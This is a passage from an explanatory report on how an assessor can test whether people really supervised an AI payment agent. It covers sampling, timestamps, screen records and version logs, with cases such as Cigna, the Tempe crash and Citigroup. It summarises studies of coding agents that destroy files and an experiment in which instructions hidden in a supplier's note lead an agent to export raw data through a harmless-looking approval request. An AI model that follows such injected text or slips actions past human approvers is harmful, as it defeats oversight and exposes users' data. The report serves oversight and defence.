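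These evaluators work inside the companies permanently or for long periods, under an arrangement the companies committed to voluntarily. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in October that standards for their access, reporting and funding were not settled. METR and the research group Redwood had earlier investigated an incident at OpenAI, also with the company's agreement. An assessor who depends on permission should publish the terms alongside her findings, including whether the company chose the witnesses.

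### How many cases to check

Once she has the records, the assessor has to decide how many payments to examine. Suppose she picks 59 at random and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of all the payments were faulty, the chance that all 59 were sound would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. Because this is below 5%, she can rule out an exception rate of 5% or more "at 95% confidence". With 58 payments the chance is 5.1%, which just misses the usual standard.

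To rule out an exception rate of p, she needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) clean cases, rounded up. For a 1% rate, that is 299 cases. Dividing 3 by p gives an approximate answer.

These samples support statements about rates, but they are almost useless for a claim about *every* payment. Suppose the agent made 12,400 payments and three had no approval. Those three contradict the bank's claim, but the assessor's sample probably won't include any of them.

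| Payments checked at random | Exception rate ruled out if all are clean | Chance of including at least one of the three |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 299 | 1% | 7% |
| 1,240 | 0.24% | 27% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 56% |
| 12,400 | None left to estimate | 100% |

The third row is a 10% sample, the rate the EDPS checklist gives as an example. It would miss all three payments nearly three times out of four. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, she would have to check about 7,800 payments, or 63% of the total. A fixed percentage also works poorly when there are few payments. If the agent had made only 200, a 10% sample would be 20 payments, and finding no exceptions among them would still be consistent with an exception rate of nearly 14%.

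Matching all the approvals is the better method. If both exports contain a payment number, a simple query can compare 12,400 payments with the approval log and list those without a match, which she can then examine by hand. The same query can check whether each approval came before the payment, how long the case was open, and whether the approver's limit covered the amount. These checks cover most of propositions 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the payment example. Rejections and stop commands (propositions 6 and 7) are usually rare enough to examine in full.

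Sampling makes sense when each check takes a long time. Suppose it takes forty minutes to reconstruct what was on an approver's screen. Checking 59 screens would take about 39 hours, 299 would take about 200, and all 12,400 would take more than 8,000. The assessor can reasonably stop at 59 or 299, but her finding must then be about a rate. Fifty-nine correct screens are consistent with as many as 620 wrong ones among the 12,400, so they can't support proposition 3 as it stands. Her method must also reliably recognise a wrong screen. If it spots only half of them, a clean sample of 59 rules out only error rates above about 10%, rather than those above 5%.

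The assessor has to draw the sample herself from the payment system's list, because the approval log leaves out any payment made without an approval. If she spreads the 59 cases over eight approvers, she can't draw the same conclusion about each approver as about the whole group. For that she needs 59 cases for each approver, or 472 in all.

She also has to fix the sample size in advance, rather than adding cases until the result looks better. If one of the 59 cases is faulty, the rate she can rule out rises to about 7.8%. To allow for one faulty case and still rule out 5%, she needs to plan for 93 cases from the start.

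### Trade secrets and the privacy of reviewers

The bank and the software company will object to parts of the request, and some of their objections are reasonable. The agent's instructions may contain the bank's rules for spotting fraud, which would help a fraudster. The software company may not want a customer's auditor to read its source code.

Restricted access deals with much of this. METR (2026) sorts the data it receives from AI companies into four levels, from published results to highly sensitive information, such as details of training, release dates and internal incidents. A bank could similarly send the approval times as a file and let the assessor read the fraud rules only on its premises. She can check whether the instructions changed between January and June without reading them if the bank supplies a hash of each day's instructions, made at the time. A hash is a short fingerprint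 computed from a file, which changes if the file does. To find out whether the instructions required approval, she or someone she trusts has to read them.

Bouzoukas accepts redaction, controlled access and structured summaries as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. If the bank redacts a record, it should therefore leave the payment number and time visible, mark each removal and give the reason for it. The permitted reasons should be narrow. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are looser. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", which could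 cover a great deal. When a redaction hides a fact that a proposition depends on, the reviewer should mark that proposition "undecidable", even if the redaction is justified.

A log of when each payment approver opened a case and how fast they decided also tracks their work, so a manager could use it to discipline the slowest. The log may also change how they behave. *Record Sufficiency* cites a survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation thought it was for the better, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

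The best protection is to collect less data. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the payment claim, those fields are the time a case opened, the time of the decision, the decision itself and a code for the approver, but not webcam images or keystrokes. The bank can replace names with codes if it uses the same codes in the register of rights, so that the assessor can still check each person's limit. In a team of three, though, everyone will know who "Approver B" is, so the bank should also agree in writing not to use the assessor's findings to discipline individual approvers for slow work. Both sides should set a date for deleting the copies, which has to fall after the end of any dispute about the findings so that the next assessor doesn't find the same months missing.

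## Timestamps: whether the decision came first and whether there was time to make it

When the exports arrive, the assessor can start with the timestamps, because the query that matches payments with approvals can also check them. The results depend on whether the bank's systems recorded the right moments.

### Six times for each case

The assessor should ask for six times for every payment. The example below follows one supplier's invoice through an afternoon.

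| Time to request | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Output produced | 14:00:05 | The agent finishes its proposal |
| Case presented | 14:00:20 | The proposal appears in the approver's queue |
| Case opened | 14:21:10 | The approver opens it |
| Decision recorded | 14:24:40 | The server stores her approval |
| Action takes effect | 14:24:41 | The payment system accepts the payment |
| Last moment to reverse it | 14:30:00 | The outgoing batch closes, and the bank now needs the payee's agreement to get the money back |

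The last of these is rarely logged, so the bank has to work it out from the payment scheme's rules. It varies a great deal. An instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, and nobody can reverse an email once it is sent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) includes reversibility and time-criticality among five criteria for deciding how much autonomy to give AI in software security, and the six times measure both.

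Each interval between two of these times answers a different question.

| Interval | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Produced to presented | 15 seconds | Whether the case reached a person before its data went out of date |
| Presented to opened | 20 min 50 s | How long the case waited, and whether anyone opened it at all |
| Opened to decision | 3 min 30 s | The most time the approver can have spent on it on screen |
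| Decision to effect | 1 second | Whether the approval came first |
| Presented to last moment | 29 min 40 s | How long a supervisor had to object, if the agent acts unless someone stops it |
| Decision to last moment | 5 min 20 s | How long the approver had to change her mind |
| Effect to last moment | 5 min 19 s | How long a later reviewer had to undo the payment |

Many approval tools don't record when a person opens a case. The assessor then knows only that 24 minutes and 20 seconds passed between presentation and decision, and the payment spent most of that time in a queue. If a bank reports this figure as its review time, a longer backlog will make its approvers look more thorough. If the tool does record openings, the assessor should first check for approved cases that nobody opened.

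### When two clocks disagree

The approval and payment times usually come from different systems, each with its own clock. If either clock may be wrong by up to three seconds, the logs can't establish the order of two events recorded two seconds apart. Suppose they show an approval at 14:24:40 and a payment at 14:24:42. If the approval system's clock was three seconds slow and the payment system's was three seconds fast, the payment happened at 14:24:39 and the approval at 14:24:43, four seconds too late.

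If the two clocks may be wrong by up to e₁ and e₂, and the timestamps are in units of g, the records prove which event came first only when the recorded gap is at least e₁ + e₂ + g. With three-second errors and timestamps in whole seconds, the gap must be at least seven seconds. In the earlier email example, the approval came four seconds before the delivery, so records from clocks this inaccurate couldn't have proved the order for that email either. Extra decimal places don't help, because a clock that is three seconds wrong can still print microseconds.

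Securities regulators have had to address this problem because they reconstruct trades from the records of many firms. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017), known as RTS 25, set limits on clock error under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in lane without the driver's help, requires a device that records events such as a request for the driver to take over or the driver's intervention. The last column of the table applies the formula above to two systems that only just meet each standard.

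| Type of event | Largest clock error allowed | Unit of the timestamp | Gap needed to prove the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading (RTS 25) | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 201 microseconds |
| Trading in which a person has to respond (RTS 25) | 1 second | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| All other trading (RTS 25) | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | 3 milliseconds |
| Automated driving (UN Regulation 157) | 1 second | 1 second | 3 seconds |

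RTS 25 ceased to apply on 1 March 2026. Its replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025), keeps the one-second limit for trading venues where a person has to respond. The Commission reasons that few such events fall within the same second, and that people take time to agree and record a trade anyway. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI agent's payments. The approver may take minutes, but the software can release the money milliseconds after her click, or milliseconds before it if something has gone wrong.

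The replacement also requires trading firms to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply a timestamp, and to show that this point stays the same. An assessor should ask the bank to do the same. If an upgrade in April moved the timestamp from the approver's browser to the server, review times from before and after the upgrade are not comparable.

The time between opening and decision is usually reliable even if the clock is wrong, because one system records both and a constant error cancels out. If the approval system sends a message to the payment system and both log it, the assessor can estimate how far apart their clocks are. A message that seems to arrive two seconds before it left shows that the clocks disagree by at least two seconds. Time zone differences cause much larger errors, but these are easier to spot. If one log uses Central European local time and the other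 uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), they differ by one hour until the clocks change on 29 March 2026 and by two hours afterwards.

The best way to establish the order of events doesn't rely on a clock. If the payment system accepts a payment only with an approval number, and stores that number at the same time, the approval must have come first. The assessor still has to check that nobody could have predicted the number or added it later.

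### What a trusted timestamp proves

A bank may answer doubts about its logs by pointing to trusted timestamps. The usual standard is RFC 3161, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2001. The bank computes a hash of a record and sends only the hash to an outside timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, signs the result and sends it back. Anyone with the record can later recompute the hash and check the signature.

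A timestamp signed by a timestamping authority proves that the record existed, in exactly this form, no later than the time on the stamp. This guards against backdating. A clerk who fills in missing approvals on 31 March can't obtain a stamp dated 14 March unless the authority is dishonest or someone has stolen its signing key.

The stamp shows only the latest time the record could have been made. An approval stamped at 14:25 may describe a click at 14:24 or at nine that morning. A record is provably *no older* than a certain time only if it contains something nobody could have known before then, such as a random number the assessor issued that day. The stamp proves that the approval preceded the payment only if the stamp is earlier than a reliable payment time.

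The timestamping authority never sees the record, so its stamp doesn't show that the record is true. Nor does the stamp identify the person who clicked or show that the file is complete. A bank could have two versions of a record stamped, one showing an approval and the other a rejection, and later produce whichever suits it.

### Was there enough time for everyone's reviews?

The next test doesn't require individual review times. The assessor multiplies the number of cases by the shortest time a person would need to review one properly, then compares the result with the hours reviewers had available. If the reviews would have taken longer than the available hours, some cases did not get a proper review, whatever the approval log contains.

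Reviewing the bank's 12,400 payments at three minutes each would take 620 hours. Over six months that is about five hours per working day, which one full-time approver could manage. But payments bunch at the end of the month. If 600 arrive on 30 April and two approvers each have six hours for this work, the reviews would need 30 hours, but the approvers have only 12, enough for 240 payments. At least 360 would get less than three minutes. The assessor should therefore run the test for each day and each approver, as well as for the whole period. The EDPS checklist covers workload in general terms, and this test is one way to quantify it.

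Passing the test shows only that the approvers had enough hours, which they could have spent on something else. A failure is more informative, particularly if the assessor made assumptions that favour the bank, such as that approvers took no breaks.

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, is the best-known example of a company whose reviews would fail this test. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on its PxDx system, which compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. If they don't match, a company doctor signs the denial. Laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 in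 January and February. Former employees said that doctors signed denials in batches, and one said that fifty took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. For a more realistic minimum, the assessor could use Cigna's own targets. A ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, a group of doctors who campaign for public health insurance, reports that Cigna's dashboards from early 2022 allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. At that rate, 300,000 reviews would take 20,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 63 doctors. Four minutes could be too strict a minimum, because a prior authorisation may be harder to review than a claim for a blood test.

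The choice of minimum hardly affects the result for the doctor with 121,000 denials, though. Two months contain about 320 working hours, which would give her about 9.5 seconds per claim even with no other duties. Spending 20 seconds on each would have taken about 670 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In an interview broadcast by OPB, a public broadcaster, the presenter read out Cigna's argument that automation gives doctors more time for complex reviews. The ProPublica reporter replied that the system does approve some claims automatically, but that the 300,000 were all denials. These may be good reasons for having the system, but they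 don't explain how a doctor could examine a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

The weakest part of the evidence is what the numbers mean. They come from a spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx", which former Cigna doctors said counts denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about it. An assessor would ask for the column's definition and the underlying log. The doctors' account has some support from Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, who told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

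Two Cigna members later sued in federal court in California, alleging that the company failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that the complaint also gives the figure of 1.2 seconds. The complaint closely follows ProPublica's wording and contains allegations rather than findings, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

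The timing is strong evidence that doctors denied some claims without reading the patient's file. It doesn't cast doubt on whether a doctor signed each denial, and it can't show how many denials were wrong. One patient won his appeal over a $350 vitamin D test when an outside doctor found the test medically necessary, but one successful appeal is little evidence about the other claims.

### Testing a claim of supervision: the Tempe crash

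On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under computer control struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used several separate records to check whether that arrangement had worked, including the driving system's data, footage from a camera facing the operator, the log of the tablet she used to interact with the system, and records of video streaming on her phone. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

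| Time before impact | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 min 12 s | The operator restarts automated driving and does not use the tablet again | Tablet log |
| About 6 s | The operator looks down | Camera |
| 5.6 s | The system first detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle | Driving system |
| About 2 s | Full braking from this point would still stop the car in time | NTSB's calculation |
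| 1.2 s | The system recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Driving system |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up | Camera |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds an alert | Driving system |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer | Driving system |

The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no interaction for the last 19 minutes. The streaming provider's records showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., covering the entire trip. The records gave times only to the minute, but that was precise enough, because even with a clock error of a minute, the programme would still have been playing for nearly the whole drive.

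No single record was enough to establish that the operator was watching her phone. A programme can play with nobody watching, and the camera showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console but did not show the phone. Together, the records made a strong case that she was watching it. The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the phone visually distracting her, and that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

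In the same timeline, the alert came about 1.8 seconds after the last moment to prevent the crash, so an operator who waited for the system to warn her would have been too late. Uber had designed the one-second delay to avoid needless hard braking after false alarms, and it depended on the operator to notice the danger herself. The NTSB also counted Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing causes.

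Even with detailed data, NTSB couldn't tell whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took over, because the alert and her steering were 0.18 seconds apart and there was a slight communication delay. The order made no difference to the outcome here. If a bank's payment and a stop command were that close together, their order could determine whether the stop worked.

### Review time as a measure of attention

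The operator in Tempe sat in front of the controls for 39 minutes on public roads. A log of her presence would have shown no problem, but she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, and nothing happened. Similarly, a payment at the bank can stay open on the screen while the approver is at lunch.

Overlapping reviews also inflate review times. Suppose an approver opens ten payments at 10:00 and approves them all at 10:03. Each record shows a three-minute review, which meets the policy, but she had an average of only 18 seconds per payment. The assessor should look at the gaps between one approver's decisions as well as the time each case was open. The assessor can also add up the review times for each person and shift. If an approver recorded eleven hours of reviews in a seven-hour shift, some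 of them overlapped.

Short times can mislead as well. Renewing a 40-euro subscription with a known supplier may need only a few seconds. An approver may also have read the contract on paper or in another program before she opened the payment. Comparing easy and difficult cases helps. If she approves the subscription and a 240,000-euro payment to a new bank account, and spends eight seconds on each, the short time on the large payment is much more worrying.

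To set a fair minimum, the assessor can time several competent people doing the review on the same screens. She should do this before she sees the bank's times, and choose a figure below the fastest proper review. A faster approval is strong evidence that the approver didn't read the case on screen, provided that one clock recorded both ends of the interval and the approver hadn't seen the material earlier. Hundreds of such approvals are stronger evidence, because earlier reading can't plausibly explain them all. The 1.2-second average at Cigna would be hard to defend under almost any minimum.

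No review time is long enough to show that the approver checked the payment. A careful approver and an absent one can both leave a payment open for ten minutes. Research that NTSB cites also found that people are worse at noticing a system's failures when it rarely fails, so a long period of uneventful supervision should not reassure anyone. Even an attentive approver may not judge independently, because, as Ghanem points out, a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. A long review time is therefore consistent with the bank's claim but does not confirm it. To find out whether the approver would have noticed a wrong payment, the assessor needs other evidence, such as a test with seeded cases.

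## Displayed information: what the person could see when deciding

To establish what an approver could have known, the assessor needs a record of what was on her screen when she decided. Organisations often offer weaker evidence, such as a database entry showing that the information existed somewhere, and conclude that the approver knew it.

### Four layers between the system and the approver

The table separates four things that records often merge, using the earlier case of a supplier whose bank account changed the day before a payment.

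| Layer | Example | Record to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| What the system knew | The supplier register contains the new account and the date of the change | The register's history |
| What it sent to the interface | The payee's name, the amount, the new account and the date of the change | The data the server sent to the approver's browser |
| What the screen showed without scrolling or clicking | The name and the amount, with the rest under a "Details" tab | A screenshot, or a copy of the page with the window size |
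| What the person read | Unknown | Usually none |

The assessor can locate the fault by checking whether the server sent the date of the change and where the screen showed it. If the server never sent it, the approver could not have seen it on that screen. If it was under the tab, she could have found it, but only if she had a reason to look. If it was in large type next to the amount, the question is why she approved the payment anyway.

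Records can usually establish what the person could see, but not what she read. A click on the "Details" tab shows that the text appeared, not that she read or understood it. Eye-tracking could show where she looked, but it would seriously invade her privacy, and people can look straight at a number without noticing that it is wrong.

In the payment example, proposition 3 states that the approver's screen "showed" the payee, the amount and the bank account. The decision rule should define "showed" as "in view on the screen", because most people who rely on the bank's claim would assume it means that. An account number under a closed tab would not count, even though it had reached the browser.

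### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader was confirming their own order, not one from an AI agent. The case is useful because two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published what was on the screens. This account draws on the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

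The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars, which created a basket of 349 stocks. To confirm the basket's size, the trader checked a single figure, which the software normally calculates by multiplying the number of units by the index price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

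A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling down first. The most relevant warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom of the list. It gave no figure, only a message that the total could not be found because market data was missing.

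The trader overrode the soft warnings, while the hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth 248 billion dollars. A final confirmation box showed the remaining 291 orders worth about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK". Later controls blocked or suspended most of these orders, but Citigroup sold shares worth 1.4 billion dollars in about 14 minutes. The trader then noticed a wrong position on a separate risk screen and cancelled the rest.

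Several European share indices fell briefly during the incident, and Citigroup lost 48 million dollars. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both for failings that went well beyond the pop-up. In particular, the London desk had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although the New York desk had had one since 2013.

A log of clicks would show two confirmations, so the control might appear to have operated twice. But the two screens showed very different information. The long list of warnings gave the trader little usable information, and the FCA called it poorly designed. The final box displayed a total more than 3,000 times the intended sale. A copy of that box would be good evidence that the trader could see the size of the order, but no evidence that the trader took it in.

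Most alerts about suspended orders also never reached the team supervising trading for signs of disorderly markets. Its monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234, according to the PRA. An assessor testing a claim of supervision should therefore count the alerts that appeared on the supervisor's screen, not those the system generated.

### Air France 447 and the display that was not recorded

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots lost control of the aircraft while the captain was out of the cockpit. Investigators recovered the flight recorders, but they had not recorded everything the pilots saw.

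The rules at the time required a recording of the flight parameters displayed on the left side of the cockpit, but the co-pilot flying the aircraft was in the right-hand seat. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French air accident investigator, lists what was not recorded from the right-side displays, including speed, altitude and the position of the flight director bars, which show a pilot how to steer.

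The BEA thought that the flight director's indications might have led the crew to believe that their actions were correct, but because of this gap it had to reconstruct those indications from other data. Such reconstructions depend on assumptions. For example, the caption to the reconstructed system warning screen includes the condition "if no message has been erased".

The BEA recommended recording the missing parameters. It also asked for an image recorder that covers the whole instrument panel, with very strict rules to keep the images confidential. It noted that investigators had made many recommendations on this subject over the previous ten years, but there had been no real progress.

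A bank that requires two approvals for large payments can have the same gap. The payments officer may see the full invoice on a desktop screen, while the director who gives the second approval sees only a name and an amount on a phone. The assessor needs a record of both displays, and the director's may be missing.

### Three ways to preserve a screen

The bank can save an image of the screen, a copy of the page, or the ingredients needed to rebuild it.

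| Method | Cost | Privacy burden | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Cheap to store, slow to check in bulk | Highest, because it can capture other windows | It shows one moment and misses what appeared before or after |
| Stored copy of the rendered page | Moderate, because the bank must save images, fonts and layout too | Medium, because it contains all the data on the page, including hidden fields | It includes text that was out of view, or loads new data when someone opens it |
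| Template version plus data | Cheapest to store, but the bank must keep old software working | Lowest, because the bank can choose which fields to keep | It shows what the screen should have displayed, not what it did display |

Storage is rarely a good reason to refuse screenshots. If each takes 300 kilobytes, images of all 12,400 payments in the earlier example would take up less than 4 gigabytes. Checking them is harder, because someone has to read the payee's name from each picture or use software that may misread it. A screenshot taken as the case opened may also show an empty field that filled in a second later. If the software captures the entire monitor, the file may include a colleague's message or another customer's account.

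A stored page is easier to search because its text is saved as text. However, a copy opened in September may fetch the supplier's details from the server again and show the account number current at that time. The bank can prevent this by saving the values with the page. It should also save the window size and scroll position, because without them the assessor can't tell whether a warning was in view or three screens further down.

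Rebuilding the screen from its template and data is the most practical method for large numbers of payments, if the bank also keeps the version of the interface that was used. But the rebuilt screen can be badly wrong in the cases that matter. At Citigroup, a reconstruction with a working price feed would have shown 444 billion dollars in the field where the trader saw −58 million, making the trader's mistake look inexplicable. The bank must therefore store the values it sent to the screen, including blanks, defaults and error messages.

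A sensible arrangement is for the bank to keep the template and data for every payment and take screenshots of a small random sample. The assessor can then ask the bank to rebuild the sampled screens and compare them with the screenshots. She should include some screens from a day when a data feed was down, because a reconstruction that works on an ordinary day may not reproduce a fault.

### What people see before an AI agent acts

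Approval prompts are common in AI agents. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found them in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined. In coding agents, which write and run software, the prompt often shows a command that the agent will run on the user's computer if approved.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when AI agents misuse their access to files. The researchers collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers analysed 100 by hand to define the categories, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its work.

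User review was a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports, or 36%. In 80 of them the actions went through on automatic approval, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and a few involved both. These numbers don't measure how often approval fails, because people seldom post about an agent that behaved well and nobody knows the total number of approvals.

When approval is automatic, there is no display to preserve. Users can also switch to automatic approval gradually. In one example from the study, a coding agent wanted to run a script to replace a word in a text file, and the user could choose to approve the script and not be asked again about that type of editing command. If an approval log records later commands of that type as "approved", the assessor may mistake a standing permission for a series of decisions. She should ask the bank to mark which approvals came from a click and which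 from a setting.

Even when a prompt appears, it may show little of what will happen. A command can run a script whose contents determine the effect. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine-looking command to run a file called setup.py. Approving it authorises whatever code is in that file. A command to build a program can also run code from another developer's package, and that code might steal the user's login key. Even a complete command can mislead. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the computer interpreted the character as shorthand for the user's home directory and deleted that directory instead.

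The researchers' remedy was YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes and lists the files it has modified, deleted or renamed. The user then accepts or discards the changes. Agents that could inspect their changes noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. This is good evidence that a list of effects helps agents, but it doesn't show how well people would use one. Some effects also can't be held back for review, because an agent can't unread a password. For a payment agent, the equivalent is to show the approver the payments that would go out, not just the command "run batch 0314".

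### Do clearer screens lead to better decisions?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval screens on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

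Each volunteer used one of four screens and judged six harmful and six legitimate requests, which gave 960 decisions in all.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
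| The same facts as with the full log, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that stating it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. In the cases that depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30 harmful requests.

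The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, and half the requests they saw were harmful. An approver who sees one bad payment a year may well do worse. The statements of consequences in the experiment were also correct. In a separate test, the software that has to detect such consequences caught 107 of 120 violations, so a real screen would sometimes omit the problem. If the bank uses such summaries, the assessor should ask what program writes them and whether the approver can open the underlying records.

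People whose screens showed the least information decided in about half the time of those who saw the full evidence, so short review times at the bank may only mean that approvers had little to read. Even with the most successful design, people approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests, so a good screen doesn't prove good judgement.

### Linking the display, the approval and the payment

The action on an approver's screen and the action the software carries out can differ. EU payment law addresses this problem in Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, under the heading "dynamic linking". The rule applies when a customer has to authenticate an online payment, for example with a banking app. As the EU adopted it, it works as follows:

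1. The payment provider makes the customer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The customer's approval produces an authentication code that is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The provider accepts the code only if it corresponds to the amount and payee the customer agreed to.
4. Any change to the amount or the payee makes the code invalid.

The provider must also protect the displayed information from tampering at every stage. If a criminal substitutes another payee after the customer has approved the payment, the code no longer matches and the provider must refuse the payment.

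The rule protects customers and does not normally cover a bank's own staff when they approve invoices, but the bank can build approvals for its agent's payments the same way. The approval system would compute a code from the payee, account number, amount and invoice number on the screen, and the payment system would check that code against the payment it is about to make. The assessor should ask which fields the code covers and request the log of refused payments. She can then have the bank change an approved test payment by one cent to check that the payment system refuses it.

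A link of this kind ensures that the payment matches the approval, but it does not check whether the approval was sensible. It would not have stopped the Citigroup order, because the trader confirmed about $196 billion and the software passed on orders worth about that much.

The EU rule is also looser for batches, where the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees but not to the amount for each payee. If a batch contains 500 euros for one supplier and 50,000 for another, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the list of payees. A bank whose approvers handle batches should therefore include every amount and account number in the code and show them all on the screen.

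## Version state: which system the person was controlling

A payment that matches its approval exactly may still have come from a system the bank never tested. The agent can keep its name and approval screen while the software company replaces the model, adds a tool or rewrites the instructions. The agent's own log may not show these changes. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that such a log can record which tools an agent used without recording which version of the policy allowed it to use them.

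### What to identify for the moment of decision

The assessor needs to know which version of each of eight things was in use when the approver clicked. The examples below are for the payment of 240,000 euros on 14 March.

| Item | Example | Why it matters for human control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version that produced the proposal | Another version may make different mistakes |
| System instructions | The standing text the software sends to the model with each request, also called the system prompt | They can change the agent's proposals while the model stays the same |
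| Tools and their definitions | The function that creates a payment, and the fields it accepts | A new "pay now" option could bypass the approval queue |
| Data sources | The supplier register, as it stood that afternoon | The agent may have used an old account number |
| Thresholds | Approval for payments above 10,000 euros | They determine which payments reach a person |
| Approval rules | Two approvers above 100,000 euros, and no automatic approval | They determine whether the money waits |
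| Interface | The release number of the approval screen | It determines what the approver could see |
| Policy given to the reviewer | The edition of the payment policy she was working from | It told her what to check |

Zhao and colleagues propose a similar test for the claim that "the deployed agent is the one we documented". The record of each run must identify the model, the tool definitions and controls such as the approval gate, and these identifiers must match the versions in force. Zhao and colleagues don't mention the interface or the reviewer's policy, which an assessor of human control also needs.

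A product name identifies very little on this list. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports four updates to the instructions that Anthropic published for a single model, Sonnet 3.5. The published instructions omit the descriptions of various tools and don't apply to Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own products. A bank whose agent uses the API therefore has to get the instructions from whoever wrote them, usually the software company.

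A system's current configuration doesn't establish how it was configured in March. If the approval threshold is 10,000 euros in September, it may have been 50,000 in March. Even if copies of the configuration from 1 March and 1 April are identical, someone may have changed it and reversed the change in between.

### Fixed versions and names that can move

A provider may offer the same model under two kinds of name. A fixed version identifier, often with a date in it, is supposed to refer to one model permanently. A general name refers to whichever version the provider currently chooses, so the model can change without the bank doing anything. If the log contains only the general name, the assessor needs the provider's record of which version that name referred to on 14 March.

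Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a log format with separate fields for the model the software requested and the model that responded. In their example, the software requests "claude-opus-4-8" and the response comes from "claude-opus-4-8-20260701". The example session takes place on 8 April 2026, nearly three months before the apparent date in the second model name. The log is only an illustration, but in a real one a date mismatch like this would suggest that someone had filled in the field later.

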